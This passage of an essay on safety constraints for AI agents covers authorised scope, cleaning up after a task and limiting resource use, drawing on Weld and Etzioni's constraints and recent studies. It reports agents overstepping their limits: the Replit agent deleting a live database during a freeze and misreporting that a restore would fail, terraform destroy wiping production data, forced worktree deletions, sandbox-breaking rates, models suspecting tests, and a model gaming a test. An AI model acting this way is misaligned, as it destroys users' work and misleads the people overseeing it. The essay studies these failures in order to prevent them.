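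The two reviewers disagreed about six runs. One flagged 15, the other flagged 19, and they agreed on 14 of those. If only these 14 count as correct, little more than half of the rules' 25 alarms were right. The sample doesn't mirror the whole benchmark, so readers can't simply scale the rates down by this proportion. The disagreement shows that people can interpret the limits of a request differently even when they have written guidelines and the same evidence.

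The design could also hide overstepping because the traps cover only actions the researchers anticipated, and the recording can miss changes on remote services. Nine of the 24 kinds of overstepping produced no alarms in the runs the researchers broke down by type, and they attribute this to gaps in what their tools observe.

The models are also no longer the newest. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), about six months after the study appeared. The comparison between products may stay relevant longer than the scores, because a harness can stop before a risky command whichever model issued it.

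### Stating the limits

Qu and colleagues found that stating the authorised scope in the prompt can spoil a test of whether an agent exceeds it. They ran each of 76 scenarios twice in Claude Code, changing only whether the prompt included a block of text, headed "Scope of consent", that stated what the agent was allowed to do.

| Model in Claude Code | With the statement | Without it |
|---|---|---|
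| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

For GLM-4.6, 17.1% is 13 of the 76 scenarios. In all 13, the agent overstepped only when the statement was missing, and the reverse happened in none of the scenarios. If the statement had no effect, each of these 13 would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of all 13 going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)¹³, or about 0.00024.

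If the prompt states the limits, the agent only has to compare each action with a list. Otherwise it has to work out what the user would want, as it usually must in everyday use, since few people list limits when they ask an agent to tidy a folder. An agent could score perfectly on a test that states the limits and still delete the credentials when they are unstated. Developers who test their agents with the limits written out will therefore tend to underestimate how often the agents overstep in ordinary use.

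The size of the effect is much less certain. The researchers chose the 76 scenarios by hand and say the result is an upper bound. In the main benchmark, where four other features also varied, GLM-4.6 overstepped in 14.4% of runs with no stated limits and 11.8% with explicit ones. With about 170 scenarios in each group, that 2.6-point gap is well within what chance would produce. MiniMax-M2.7's 3.1-point gap could also be chance. When the researchers repeated the smaller test for MiniMax-M2.7 without the statement, its rate was 6.6% in one run and 21.1% in another.

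The direction of the effect is still believable, because all three models did worse without the statement. A user can type a sentence such as "delete only temporary files, and leave anything you aren't sure about" in a few seconds, and it may prevent some of these mistakes.

### The Replit freeze

A stated limit protects the user only if the agent keeps to it. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying out an agent from Replit, whose platform lets people build software by describing it. Fortune reported that the agent deleted a live database during a "code and action freeze", a period in which nothing was supposed to change the live system. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

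When Lemkin questioned it, the agent acknowledged that it had run unauthorised commands and violated an explicit instruction not to proceed without human approval. It also said that restoring an earlier version of the database would not work, but Lemkin tried anyway and recovered the data. If he had accepted the agent's answer, the data might have stayed lost. The recovery reduced the harm, but the deletion was still unauthorised.

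The agent's account of its motives deserves less weight. It wrote that it had panicked after some queries returned no results, a remark that many people repeated. A language model's explanation of its own behaviour can be fluent but wrong, and this agent had just been wrong about something Lemkin could check. Most of the story comes from Lemkin's own posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the live production database and called this unacceptable.

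The freeze evidently left the agent able to write to the live database. Masad announced that Replit would automatically keep development and production databases separate, improve its tools for restoring earlier versions, and add a planning-only mode. None of these changes depends on the model becoming better at following instructions. Separating the databases removes the agent's access to the live one, and better restoration tools make mistakes easier to undo.

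An agent can overstep by disregarding a limit that the user stated or by misjudging one that the user left unstated. In the small paired test, Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 12 of the 76 scenarios when it was not told the limits and in 3 when it was. Most of its failures were probably misjudgments, because telling it the limits was enough to prevent them. The Replit agent had already been told the limits, so repeating the instruction would have been a weak remedy.

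Enforcement suits limits that a program can check. "Write nothing to the production database" can become a setting that refuses every such write. For an instruction like "Don't do anything that would annoy the client", the user has to rely on the model's judgment or review the work. Many cases are also hard to classify as disregard or misjudgment. An agent might read about a code freeze and conclude that repairing a database isn't a change to the code. The record could look the same if the agent had ignored the freeze, so someone would have to establish why it acted.

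### What developers require of their models

The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, included detailed rules on scope in its version of 27 October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). The model and the user were to share an understanding of which sub-goals the model could pursue, which side effects were acceptable (including money spent and data used), and when the model had to stop for approval. The model had to stay within that scope even if it thought going further would benefit the user. If the scope was too narrow for the task, the model was to tell the user and ask for a wider one.

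The scope could come from the product's design or from a short negotiation. In OpenAI's example, a user asks the model to book everything for a business trip to London. The model proposes flights on particular dates, three nights near Canary Wharf, a budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour limit, then asks the user to confirm. The user had not mentioned a budget, so this step makes an implied limit explicit. Every scope also needed an expiry time, and any other agent given part of the work had to obey the same limits.

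A separate rule required the model to minimise side effects within the scope, especially irreversible ones, and to prefer changes it could reverse itself over changes the user would have to reverse. Before an irreversible step, it might back up the data, try a dry run or record how to repair the result.

OpenAI illustrated this with a user who wants to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete promotional e-mails from the past six months. The approved reply offers to show a list before unsubscribing and to archive the e-mails instead of deleting them. The user had asked for the deletion, so it was within the authorised scope, and someone with a full mailbox might reasonably find this caution tiresome.

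OpenAI replaced that version a year later. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganises the rules around five values. The first is faithfulness to human intent and the second is minimising harm. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions.

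Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the two versions of the spec similar in philosophy and practice, but one change bears directly on destructive actions. OpenAI moved the rule on controlling side effects from root level, which users cannot override, to user level, which they can override by saying so. Mowshowitz regrets this change, but also reports an AI model's assessment that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do.

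The change reverses the ranking that Weld and Etzioni proposed in 1994, which put their constraints above the user's commands. This works for a user wiping a laptop, whose explicit order should prevail, but less well when a colleague has a dataset on the shared disk, because the user who waives the caution wouldn't bear the loss. In such cases the Spec has to rely on its more general values. According to Newsroom America, one of these is care, which includes attending to the circumstances of everyone affected.

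The new version also tells the model not to get round a restriction by delegating the forbidden step or doing it indirectly. Another rule, which stays at root level, requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real unless told otherwise, even if the task appears to be a simulation or a test. This is meant to prevent mistakes such as deleting a real database that the agent took for a mock-up. Mowshowitz objects that the rule should cover all effects, since it makes little sense to treat only the side effects as real.

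Anthropic's equivalent document, the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, relies more on character and judgment than on rules. It asks Claude to be especially cautious about potentially destructive actions when working independently, because pausing for human confirmation is usually most worthwhile just before such an action. It also warns Claude against concluding too readily that a safeguard or boundary doesn't apply, and says it is better to report that the task can't be done as specified. An agent that followed this advice during the Replit freeze would have stopped and told Lemkin about the empty queries.

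These documents describe how the companies want agents to behave, but agents don't always comply. The study that reported GPT-5.3-Codex's rate of 13.8% was published about seven months after OpenAI wrote its detailed rules on scope. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* acknowledges that agents have more room to misread what users intend when there is less human oversight.

### The developers' own tests

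Before a release, developers also test whether a model stays within its limits. For one test, Anthropic weakened a sandbox so that models could reach credentials and files outside it. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, used them in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026).

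The fall from 39% to 3.1% suggests that developers can reduce this kind of overstepping considerably from one model to the next. But 3.1% is still about one scenario in 32, which would matter to someone who runs an agent many times a day if their work resembled the scenarios. It may not, since Anthropic built the scenarios to tempt agents. The figures also aren't comparable with those of Qu and colleagues, whose scenarios involve different tasks and a broader set of unauthorised actions.

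Mythos 5.2 also more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. If the model held back partly because it suspected a test, the 3.1% could be too low. OpenAI's rule about treating side effects as real is meant to address this situation, but a written rule can't guarantee that a model will behave the same way whether or not it suspects a test.

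Poor test results can also stop a release. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. Either problem alone might have stopped the release, so we can't tell from the decision how much overstepping OpenAI would tolerate in an otherwise honest model.

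## Tidiness

A tidy agent leaves things as it found them, as far as its goal allows. It may have permission to make a change but not to leave it in place. For example, a user who asks an agent to print a compressed report probably wants the file compressed again afterwards. If the agent leaves one file uncompressed, the user can fix it with one command, but hundreds of uncompressed files will fill up the disk.

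### The restore constraint

Weld and Etzioni expressed this requirement as restore(C), where C is a logical sentence such as "f is compressed". A plan satisfies restore(C) for a goal G if the following holds for every substitution θ:

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ

The symbols mean the same as in the definition of dont-disturb, and Wₙ describes the world after the last action. If the sentence was true of a file at the start, it must be true of that file at the end, unless the goal requires it to be false. As with dont-disturb, the agent doesn't have to repair anything that was wrong at the start.

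Suppose an agent needs disk space to convert a video. It deletes dataset.csv, which the user downloaded from a public website, converts the video, and downloads the dataset again. If C is "dataset.csv exists", this plan satisfies restore(C), because C is true at the start and at the end. It violates dont-disturb(C), which requires C to be true after every action, because C is false during the conversion. The difference matters if the website has withdrawn the dataset in the meantime. Both constraints protect only what C mentions, so if the user had corrected some rows, a fresh download would satisfy restore(C) but lose the corrections.

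For leftover files, C can be "f does not exist", which requires the agent to remove whatever it created. The exception for goals should let the agent keep files the user wanted, but it applies only if the goal names the file. "Create summary.txt" entails that summary.txt exists, but "Write a summary" entails only that some file contains one, so the definition counts leaving summary.txt on the disk as untidy. Weld and Etzioni's planner would still keep the file, because it gives up any clean-up that conflicts with the user's goal.

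### When the mess is expensive

An agent must obey dont-disturb constraints even when they conflict with the user's orders, but it may violate a restore constraint to carry out an order. Weld and Etzioni consider a command that the agent can carry out only by leaving one file uncompressed. They think the agent should go ahead, since the user presumably cares more about the command than about tidiness. That seems right for a compressed file, because the user can fix an ordinary mess later, whereas they may never recover a deleted thesis.

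The ranking works less well when the mess does serious harm. Suppose a user asks an agent to transcribe some recordings, and the agent rents a cloud machine for two hours at $30 an hour. The agent's account can start machines but not stop them. Since the agent can't meet the clean-up goal "no rented machine is running", it drops that goal and starts the job. If the user notices 30 days later, the bill is $21,600 for work that should have cost $60. Weld and Etzioni's construction robot has the same problem. If it can't move the steamroller off the highway afterwards, it still fills the pothole under their ranking.

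A dont-disturb constraint would be too strict here, because it would forbid the agent to run a rented machine even briefly. The user needs a rule that lets the agent violate a condition temporarily, but only if the agent can restore that condition afterwards. The user can get this effect by adding the condition to the goal, as in "transcribe the recordings and leave no machine running", because the planner must meet the whole goal or none of it. But the user has to think of adding the condition. An agent could also warn the user before it starts that it won't be able to clean up. The 1994 planner could have done this, at least in principle, because it works out the clean-up before running the plan.

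### Planning the clean-up

Weld and Etzioni's planner first finds a safe plan for the user's goal without regard to tidiness, then adds whatever actions are needed to clean up.

One of their examples is an agent that searches old mail files for a message. Suppose there are three files, of which january and february are compressed and march is not, and the user has set restore(compressed(f)). In the first phase, the planner produces a plan to uncompress january, uncompress february and search all three files. The second phase goes as follows:

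1. The planner compares the effects of each action with the constraint, using the same violation function that it uses for safety.
2. Uncompressing january breaks the constraint. Because january was compressed at the start, the planner adds the goal "january is compressed". It does the same for february.
3. The planner adds no goal for march, which was uncompressed at the start. This would be true even if the plan had used a single command to uncompress the whole folder.
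4. To meet the new goals, the planner adds two compress actions. It places them after the search, which can't read compressed files.
5. The planner checks the new actions for messes of their own.

The last step is necessary because cleaning up one mess can make another. Weld and Etzioni's example is wiping crumbs off a countertop onto a clean floor. The planner must then add an action, either to sweep the floor or to catch the crumbs as they fall. If it runs out of ways to meet a clean-up goal, it abandons that goal and tries the next.

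### When the first phase chooses badly

The method can leave a mess that the agent could have avoided. Suppose the message is unread, and the user wants unread messages to stay marked as unread. The agent could open the message in a mail program that marks it as read and has no command to reverse this, or it could search the mail file directly, which leaves the mark unchanged. Since the first phase ignores tidiness, the planner may choose the mail program. The second phase then fails because the agent has no way to restore the mark, and the user may overlook the message.

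After such a failure, the planner could return to the first phase and try another plan, but in the worst case it would have to examine every way of achieving the goal. Weld and Etzioni accepted the flaw because it had not arisen in any case they had investigated. They gave two reasons. Most software actions have an inverse, as compress does, and they conjectured that clean-up goals rarely interfere with one another. For example, recompressing january doesn't undo recompressing february, so the planner can handle them in either order. If both reasons hold, the extra planning grows only in proportion to the length of the original plan.

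Both are more convincing for the softbot's file commands than for the full range of actions agents now take. An agent usually can't take back an e-mail, and even a file can be hard to remove. One of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected describes Claude Code creating files named "nul" on Windows, where that name is reserved. The user couldn't delete the files, which damaged Git repositories.

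Another drawback of leaving the clean-up until last is that it may never happen if the run stops early. SE-ML's *Cleanup & Hygiene*, a practice guide for programmers, recommends including the clean-up in the original plan, removing temporary files after each step, and making a broader pass at the end. An agent that planned its clean-up from the start would have a reason to avoid the mail program.

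### What today's agents leave behind

The basic loop of a language-model agent has no second phase, so a run can end before the agent has cleaned up.

Several of Zhong and colleagues' reports describe files or settings that agents left behind. Claude Code's shell tool created small temporary files to keep track of the current folder and never deleted them, and one user accumulated more than 500 a day. Claude Code also wrote 1,489 lines of unwanted documentation despite a written rule against it. On Windows, Codex's sandbox added permission settings that blocked writing to the user's project folders, and the user had to remove them by hand. A tidier model would not have prevented the temporary files, which the harness created, or the permission settings, which a safeguard added. Each report is a single complaint, so they don't show how common such leftovers are.

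Agents can also leave programs running. To test a website, an agent typically starts a server, which occupies memory and a network port until somebody stops it. Whether the server counts as mess depends on the request, since a user who wants to look at the site needs it running. Forgetting a rented cloud machine is worse because the provider charges for every hour.

The best measurements cover only the code that agents submit. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) examined 7,660 successful runs by 18 models. They split each agent's changes into blocks of adjacent lines, removed one block at a time and reran the task's tests. They counted a block as unneeded if the tests still passed without it. They also replayed each run to find the step at which the agent wrote the block.

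Researchers who studied unneeded code in agents' work had expected much of it to be left over from debugging. On the larger of their two sets of tasks, only 154 of 3,987 unneeded blocks (3.9%) were, and agents almost never left temporary scripts in the finished work. Agents wrote 83% of the unneeded code while building the fix. On average, about 11% of an agent's code blocks were unneeded, compared with nearly 14% for human developers, though the developers did better on a stricter check that also compared the code's behaviour.

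Programming agents seem fairly good at keeping debugging leftovers out of the code they hand over. But Goel and colleagues looked only at files in the finished change. Their figures would not include a server left running, an altered setting, a full temporary folder or anything left by a failed run.

Agents also clean up less when nobody asks them to. In *RepoClean*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took code that developers had deleted from 34 Python projects and put it back into newer versions, where it caused tests to fail. They told three models either to clean up the obsolete code or simply to repair the project. When told only to repair the project, the models removed 28 to 37 percentage points less of the old code. This suggests that users who want cleanup should ask for it, although leaving the code in place isn't untidiness in Weld and Etzioni's sense, since the agent didn't make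 the mess.

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* says that Claude models may create temporary files as a scratchpad, which can improve their work, and offers a sample instruction to remove these files at the end of the task. It also suggests telling the model not to discard unfamiliar files, which may be somebody's work in progress. An agent can follow both instructions only if it knows which files it created.

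### Cleaning up other people's things

Mistakes in cleaning up can do far more harm than the mess. In one of Zhong and colleagues' reports, a user told Copilot to delete the files it had created, and it deleted all the project's code. In another, a Cursor user switched off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. The earlier example of the folder with the only copy of the live system's credentials also involved a clean-up task.

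Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives two examples adapted from the company's internal log of incidents. An engineer asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a Git project). The agent searched the shared server for branches that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, although the engineer may have meant only those on one computer. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

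The 1994 planner was less prone to this error because it derived its clean-up goals from the effects of its own plan, so it had no reason to delete a file that existed before it started. Its dont-disturb constraints also took priority over its restore constraints, so they could block a harmful clean-up action. A language model has to work out from the conversation which files it created. Harnesses condense long conversations to save space, and could lose a list of those files in the process. Zhong and colleagues link 28 reports to instructions that were lost in this way.

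Experiments confirm that thorough cleaning is risky. On the 113 *RepoClean* tasks where some tests passed beforehand, the seven models broke at least one of those tests in 115 of 791 runs, or about 15%. In 72 of those runs, the model also repaired something, so a user could easily have mistaken the work for a success. One model, Kimi K3, deleted a function that the program still needed, then wrote and passed a test that checked only that the function was gone.

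Goel and colleagues compared two ways of removing unneeded code from finished work. In the first, they asked models to justify each block and delete any they couldn't. The models found 35.5% of the unneeded blocks, and their deletions broke 1.8% of the solutions. In the second, an automatic method removed each block unless its removal made the agent's own tests or the project's existing tests fail. This method found 67.3% of the unneeded blocks but broke about 11% of the solutions. The comparison is rough because the two methods covered different sets of solutions, but the more thorough method clearly broke more of them.

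An agent that isn't sure who owns a file should usually leave it and tell the user, because a wrong deletion may be permanent, while an unwanted file only takes up a little space. If a leftover resource is billed by the hour, the agent can often stop it without deleting it. A stopped cloud database, for instance, keeps its data and is billed only for storage.

### Knowing what the agent made

The most direct remedy is for the harness to record everything the agent creates and let the agent delete only what is in the record. The record has to be complete, which is difficult when a script creates files that the harness doesn't detect. Git is a poor substitute because, as Zhong and colleagues point out, it misses files outside the project and any that the user has configured it to ignore.

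The record also has to distinguish files the agent created from files it only changed. A reply in *Undo delete the file completely*, a thread on Cursor's user forum, confirms a known bug in which undoing an agent's work could delete a file that the agent had only modified. In *Clicking undo after agent finishes work deletes the file*, a user reports losing a file that existed before the agent touched it. Even an accurate record can go out of date. If the agent creates notes.txt and the user then writes in it, the record still lists the file as the agent's, but deleting it would destroy the user's work.

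A record can also cover too much. The blogger alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, describes a clean-up in February 2026 that went wrong for this reason. The project used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources and lists the ones it manages in a "state file". The developer had moved to a new computer and left this file on the old one. Claude Code then ran Terraform, which found no record of existing resources and began to duplicate them all.

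The developer stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. The agent began deleting them one by one while the developer fetched the old state file for comparison. The agent unpacked this file over the current one, then said it would run `terraform destroy` because this would be "cleaner and simpler". HashiCorp's *Destroy a resource* explains that this command destroys all resources unless the user names particular ones. The command deleted a course website's live database, which held two and a half years of students' work, and the automatic backups.

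Amazon's support staff found a surviving copy and restored it after 24 hours. The developer had seen the agent's announcement, thought it logical, and later accepted the blame. The old state file correctly listed what Terraform had created, but that included the live system, which was created long before this task began. A clean-up record therefore has to include the run that created each item, not just the tool.

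A second remedy is to give the agent its own directory, which the user can delete without sorting its contents. Git supports this with worktrees, extra working copies of a project that share one history. But deleting the directory can destroy people's work if they use it too. In Mergify's *the day my ai agent deleted 29 git worktrees*, an employee approved a request to clean up all worktrees. Git normally refuses to remove a worktree that contains unsaved changes, but the agent had needed the --force option for an earlier removal and used it again for the rest, destroying the unfinished work in them. Deletion can also reach files outside the directory through links. In another of Zhong and colleagues' reports, Claude Code removed some worktrees on Windows, followed links called junctions inside them, and permanently deleted folders from the user's profile.

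A disposable environment separates the agent's work more thoroughly. The agent runs in a container or virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer, and the user deletes it afterwards, along with all the temporary files, settings and servers inside. The user must copy out the results first, because any left inside are deleted too.

An agent's environment can also be left behind. *ThunderAgent* (2026) describes a system for running many agents at once, in which abandoned environments would otherwise pile up on the disk. As soon as an agent's program ends, the system removes its sandbox, closes its network connections and frees its computing capacity, which keeps disk use nearly constant. This works because the system set up all of these and detects when each program finishes. It would not find a cloud machine the agent had rented from another company, or withdraw a message the agent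 had sent.

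## Thrift

Shutting down a rented machine stops the charges but doesn't recover the money already spent. Weld and Etzioni proposed thrift to limit losses like this, which clean-up can't reverse. Some of these losses are unavoidable, such as the eggs broken to make an omelette, but squandering resources is a form of harm. Weld and Etzioni therefore suggested labeling anything valuable min-consume, which would require the agent to use as little of it as possible while achieving its goal.

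### Why the thriftiest plan is hard to find

Weld and Etzioni gave no formal definition of min-consume, but it is easy to write one in the style of their other constraints. Let c(P) be the amount of a resource that plan P uses. P satisfies min-consume for that resource if P achieves the goal safely and, for every other safe plan Q that achieves it,

c(P) ≤ c(Q)

Min-consume therefore has the same drawback as a utility function: a plan can fail because a better one exists, even if the agent never considered it. Suppose an agent chooses among five actions at each of ten steps, which allows 5¹⁰ or 9,765,625 sequences. The planner can check one sequence for safety by examining its ten actions, but it may have to examine every sequence to be certain that this one is the thriftiest.

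Once a planner has found a plan that costs $3, it can shorten its search by dropping any unfinished plan that already costs more, as long as no later action earns money back. This helps little if thousands of plans cost about the same. Weld and Etzioni left the problem open, but hoped to find ideas in earlier research on resources in planning, including work on factory scheduling. They also left open what guarantees anyone could give about resource use.

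Min-consume has a second difficulty, which they don't mention. Two min-consume labels can conflict whenever there is work to do, whereas an agent can satisfy any set of dont-disturb constraints by doing nothing. For example, OpenAI's September 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a fast mode that runs up to twice as fast for twice the price. An agent can't minimise both waiting time and money there, so somebody has to give it a small utility function that sets what a minute is worth in dollars.

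### The cheapest way to free the disk

The four plans for freeing 30 GB differ in how much money and processor time they use. Suppose that compressing the logs takes 20 minutes of processor time, and that remote storage for the 35 GB thesis folder costs 2 cents per gigabyte each month, or 70 cents a month. Deleting the thesis uses essentially no money or processor time. The same is true of deleting the cache and the colleague's dataset, except that programs will later use some processor time to rebuild the cache.

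The thriftiest plan, counting only the resources used, is therefore to delete the thesis. Counting the thesis as a resource that deletion uses up could change this result, but somebody would then have to assign a value to everything on the disk, as with a utility function. It is simpler to rank thrift below safety. Dont-disturb constraints first rule out the plans that destroy the thesis or the dataset, and the agent then uses thrift to choose between compressing the logs and moving the thesis.

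If processor time costs 6 cents an hour, compressing the logs costs 2 cents once. Storage costs more than that on the first day and reaches $42 after five years, so the agent should compress the logs unless somebody needs to read them often.

Thrift also has to rank below the user's goal, because an agent uses the fewest resources by doing nothing. It should usually rank below tidiness too, because otherwise the agent would never spend processor time on recompressing a file. The exception is tidying that costs far more than it is worth, such as spending $20 on computing to remove a scratch file.

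### What a budget gains and loses

A fixed budget makes thrift easy to check again. "Use as little money as possible" becomes "spend no more than $5", and a plan with actions A₁ to Aₙ complies if

c(A₁) + … + c(Aₙ) ≤ 5

The planner keeps a running total and rejects any action that would exceed the $5 limit. It no longer has to compare plans, because any plan under the limit is acceptable. A harness can apply the same rule to a language model, whose costs are hard to predict, by blocking further calls once the budget is spent.

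A spending limit does not require the agent to spend as little as possible. Under a $5 limit, the agent can waste $4.50 on a job that needs only 50 cents, or spend the full $5 on a job that needs $5.10 and deliver nothing. A run that stops at the limit may also leave servers running or a file half converted, so the harness should reserve part of the budget for cleanup. The limit covers only the costs that somebody has counted, so a cap on the model's fees does not limit the charges for a machine that the agent has rented elsewhere.

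Experiments with step limits show how much work a budget can leave unfinished. *OSWORLD 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which agents operate a desktop computer, looking at the screen and acting at each step. The test has 108 tasks, and the median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must claim expenses for a conference trip by combining e-mailed receipts, bank records, a policy document and an earlier claim. A task counts as completed only if the result passes every checkpoint, and tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average.

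Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, the results page of a company that supported the project, gives costs for limits of 150, 300 and 500 steps. Dividing the total by the number of completed tasks shows what each success cost:

| Model | Step limit | Tasks completed | Total cost | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 150 | 5 | $1,030 | $206 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 300 | 14 | $2,470 | $176 |
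| Claude Opus 4.7 | 500 | 15 | $3,870 | $258 |
| GPT-5.5 | 150 | 14 | $1,880 | $134 |
| GPT-5.5 | 300 | 14 | $2,750 | $196 |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 14 | $2,750 | $196 |

For Opus 4.7, the tightest step limit cut the bill by almost three quarters, but it also cut the number of completed tasks by two thirds, and each completed task cost more than under the 300-step limit. Raising the limit from 300 to 500 steps added about $1,400 to the bill and produced one more completed task, which could easily be due to chance. For GPT-5.5, the tightest limit cut the bill by nearly a third without reducing the number of completed tasks, although the average partial score fell from 49.5% to 46.7%.

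A limit on steps or time that lets one agent waste resources can leave another with too little to do its task well. According to *OSWORLD 2.0*, a shortage of steps or time seriously held back Opus 4.7 on 26 of the 108 tasks and GPT-5.5 on only one. A user who sets a limit for a new agent has no such figures and will have to adjust it by trial and error.

### The rising price of each further success

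*OSWORLD 2.0* compares seven models at the 500-step limit. The last column again divides cost by success:

| Model | Completed | Cost per task | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | $72.40 | $351 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | $33.60 | $185 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | $25.50 | $196 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | $22.30 | $269 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | $2.40 | $52 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 4.6% | $6.60 | $143 |
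| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | $3.80 | $136 |

The first three models could carry out several actions in one step. This is why Opus 4.7 does better here than in the comparison of step limits, where it took one action at a time.

Among the highest-scoring models, each additional completed task costs much more. On 100 tasks, switching from GPT-5.5 to Opus 4.7 would cost $810 more and complete about five more tasks, at roughly $156 each. Switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would cost another $3,880 and complete two or three more, at about $1,600 each. Use of tokens, the fragments of text by which providers charge, followed the same pattern. GPT-5.5 used a few thousand tokens per task for each percentage point of completed tasks, while the Opus models used about 25,000 to 30,000 for each point above GPT-5.5's score.

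MiniMax M3 has the lowest cost per completed task, but it fails about 95 tasks in 100, and someone has to check which five succeeded. The most expensive model, Opus 4.8, isn't clearly worth its price either. A person paid $50 an hour would do the median task for about $80. Opus 4.8 costs nearly that much per attempt and usually leaves the work incomplete.

All seven models now have successors. Snorkel AI lists two runs of Claude Opus 5 at the same effort setting, which completed 44.3% and 31.4% of tasks. Steel.dev, which tracks such results, notes that an August revision changed the tasks and the grading, so scores from different releases aren't strictly comparable. It also lists an agent from Simular that completed 28.25% of tasks at a cost of $15.70 per attempted task, or about $56 per completed task, less than a sixth of the figure for Opus 4.8.

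Newer models also save time. OpenAI reports that on the tasks that need no internet connection, GPT-6 Astra earned 72.6% of the available credit in about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol earned 65.7% in about 75 minutes. A time budget that suits an agent now may therefore be far too generous in six months.

### An agent that filled the disk

*OSWORLD 2.0* also checks for side effects on some tasks and reports them separately from the score. Two of its eight checks concern resources: whether the agent leaves the disk too full or unexpected programs running. The others look for leaked passwords or keys, damaged documents, users added to powerful groups, altered administrator rights, open access to the display, and attempts to bypass the sandbox that confines some applications. The researchers describe individual failures but don't give a failure rate for each check.

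In one run, an agent whose task was to mix audio noticed that the disk had only about 398 MB free, then downloaded 372 MB of audio files anyway. The free space fell to zero. The download alone should have left about 26 MB, so something else presumably used the rest. The agent had a use for the files, so the download wasn't simply wasteful. But excessive disk use becomes a safety problem when the disk fills up, because other programs may be unable to save their work.

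Disk space needs a reserve, such as 2 GB that the agent must always leave unused. With that reserve, the agent could not have started the download and would have had to find space elsewhere or tell the user about the problem. A spending limit would not have helped, because the download was free.

The researchers also counted how often GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 forced their way past obstacles. GPT-5.5 bypassed the visible interface on 27 of the 108 tasks and Opus 4.7 on 45. Most of the gap comes from changes to the system's set-up, which Opus 4.7 made on 35 tasks and GPT-5.5 on six. The two models read hidden application data on 14 and 16 tasks respectively. These counts measure conduct, some of which may have harmed nobody.

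Forcing a program to close is a clearer risk. GPT-5.5 did this on 11 tasks and Opus 4.7 on 12. While making a slide presentation, GPT-5.5 ran a command five times that closes every LibreOffice window, including any with unsaved work. When LibreOffice offered to recover the open presentation, the agent chose to discard the recovery data and then confirmed the choice. Saving first and accepting the recovery would have taken a few more steps, so an agent that tried only to minimize steps would choose to kill the program.

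### Processor time and quotas

Unlike disk space, processor time can't be recovered once used, but the processor is free for other work as soon as the agent stops. Twenty minutes of compression that may inconvenience nobody at night could make a video call unusable during the day. A useful limit therefore covers both the agent's total processor time and its share of the processor at any moment.

Quotas are limits that a service sets on its customers' use, and they usually reset at a fixed time. If a team may send a mapping service 10,000 requests a day, an agent that repeats a failing request every five seconds will use up the quota in just under 14 hours. The requests may cost nothing extra, but a colleague's program that depends on the same quota will stop working until the next day. The agent therefore needs an allowance smaller than the team's and a rule for giving up on a request that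 keeps failing.

### Other people's servers

When an agent fetches web pages, it uses the server owner's resources. Web developers faced this problem in the early 1990s with robots, also called spiders, which follow links from page to page and collect what they find. Eichmann reports in *Ethical Web Agents* that many spiders didn't limit how fast they requested pages, requested the same things repeatedly, or fetched images of little use to them. Some got stuck in loops of links, or in an endless series of pages that a server generated anew for each visit.

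Martijn Koster, whose own server was under growing load, wrote guidelines for people who built web robots. Builders should first consider whether another robot was needed. If it was, they should test it locally, make it identify itself and its operator, limit how fast and how often it visited any server, collect only what they could handle, watch it while it ran, and share the results. Koster did not expect a ban to work, because robots "will never go away", as he wrote in *Important* (1994), a message to a mailing list for web developers.

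The guidelines gave server owners no way to state their own wishes, so a further standard let them list, in a file at a fixed address, which robots could visit which parts of the site. Owners could not use the file to enforce these limits, because it worked only if the robot looked for it and obeyed it.

Eichmann listed the four softbot requirements, but the rules he proposed for web agents replace thrift with "moderation", which means that an agent's pace should suit the capacity of the server and of the network in between. This is easier to follow than min-consume because it sets a limit instead of asking for the fewest possible requests. It also rightly bases that limit on the capacity of the server and network. One request a second from one agent is negligible for most servers, but if 10,000 people's agents visit the same small site at that rate, it receives 10,000 requests a second,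 and the problem wouldn't show up in any one user's budget.

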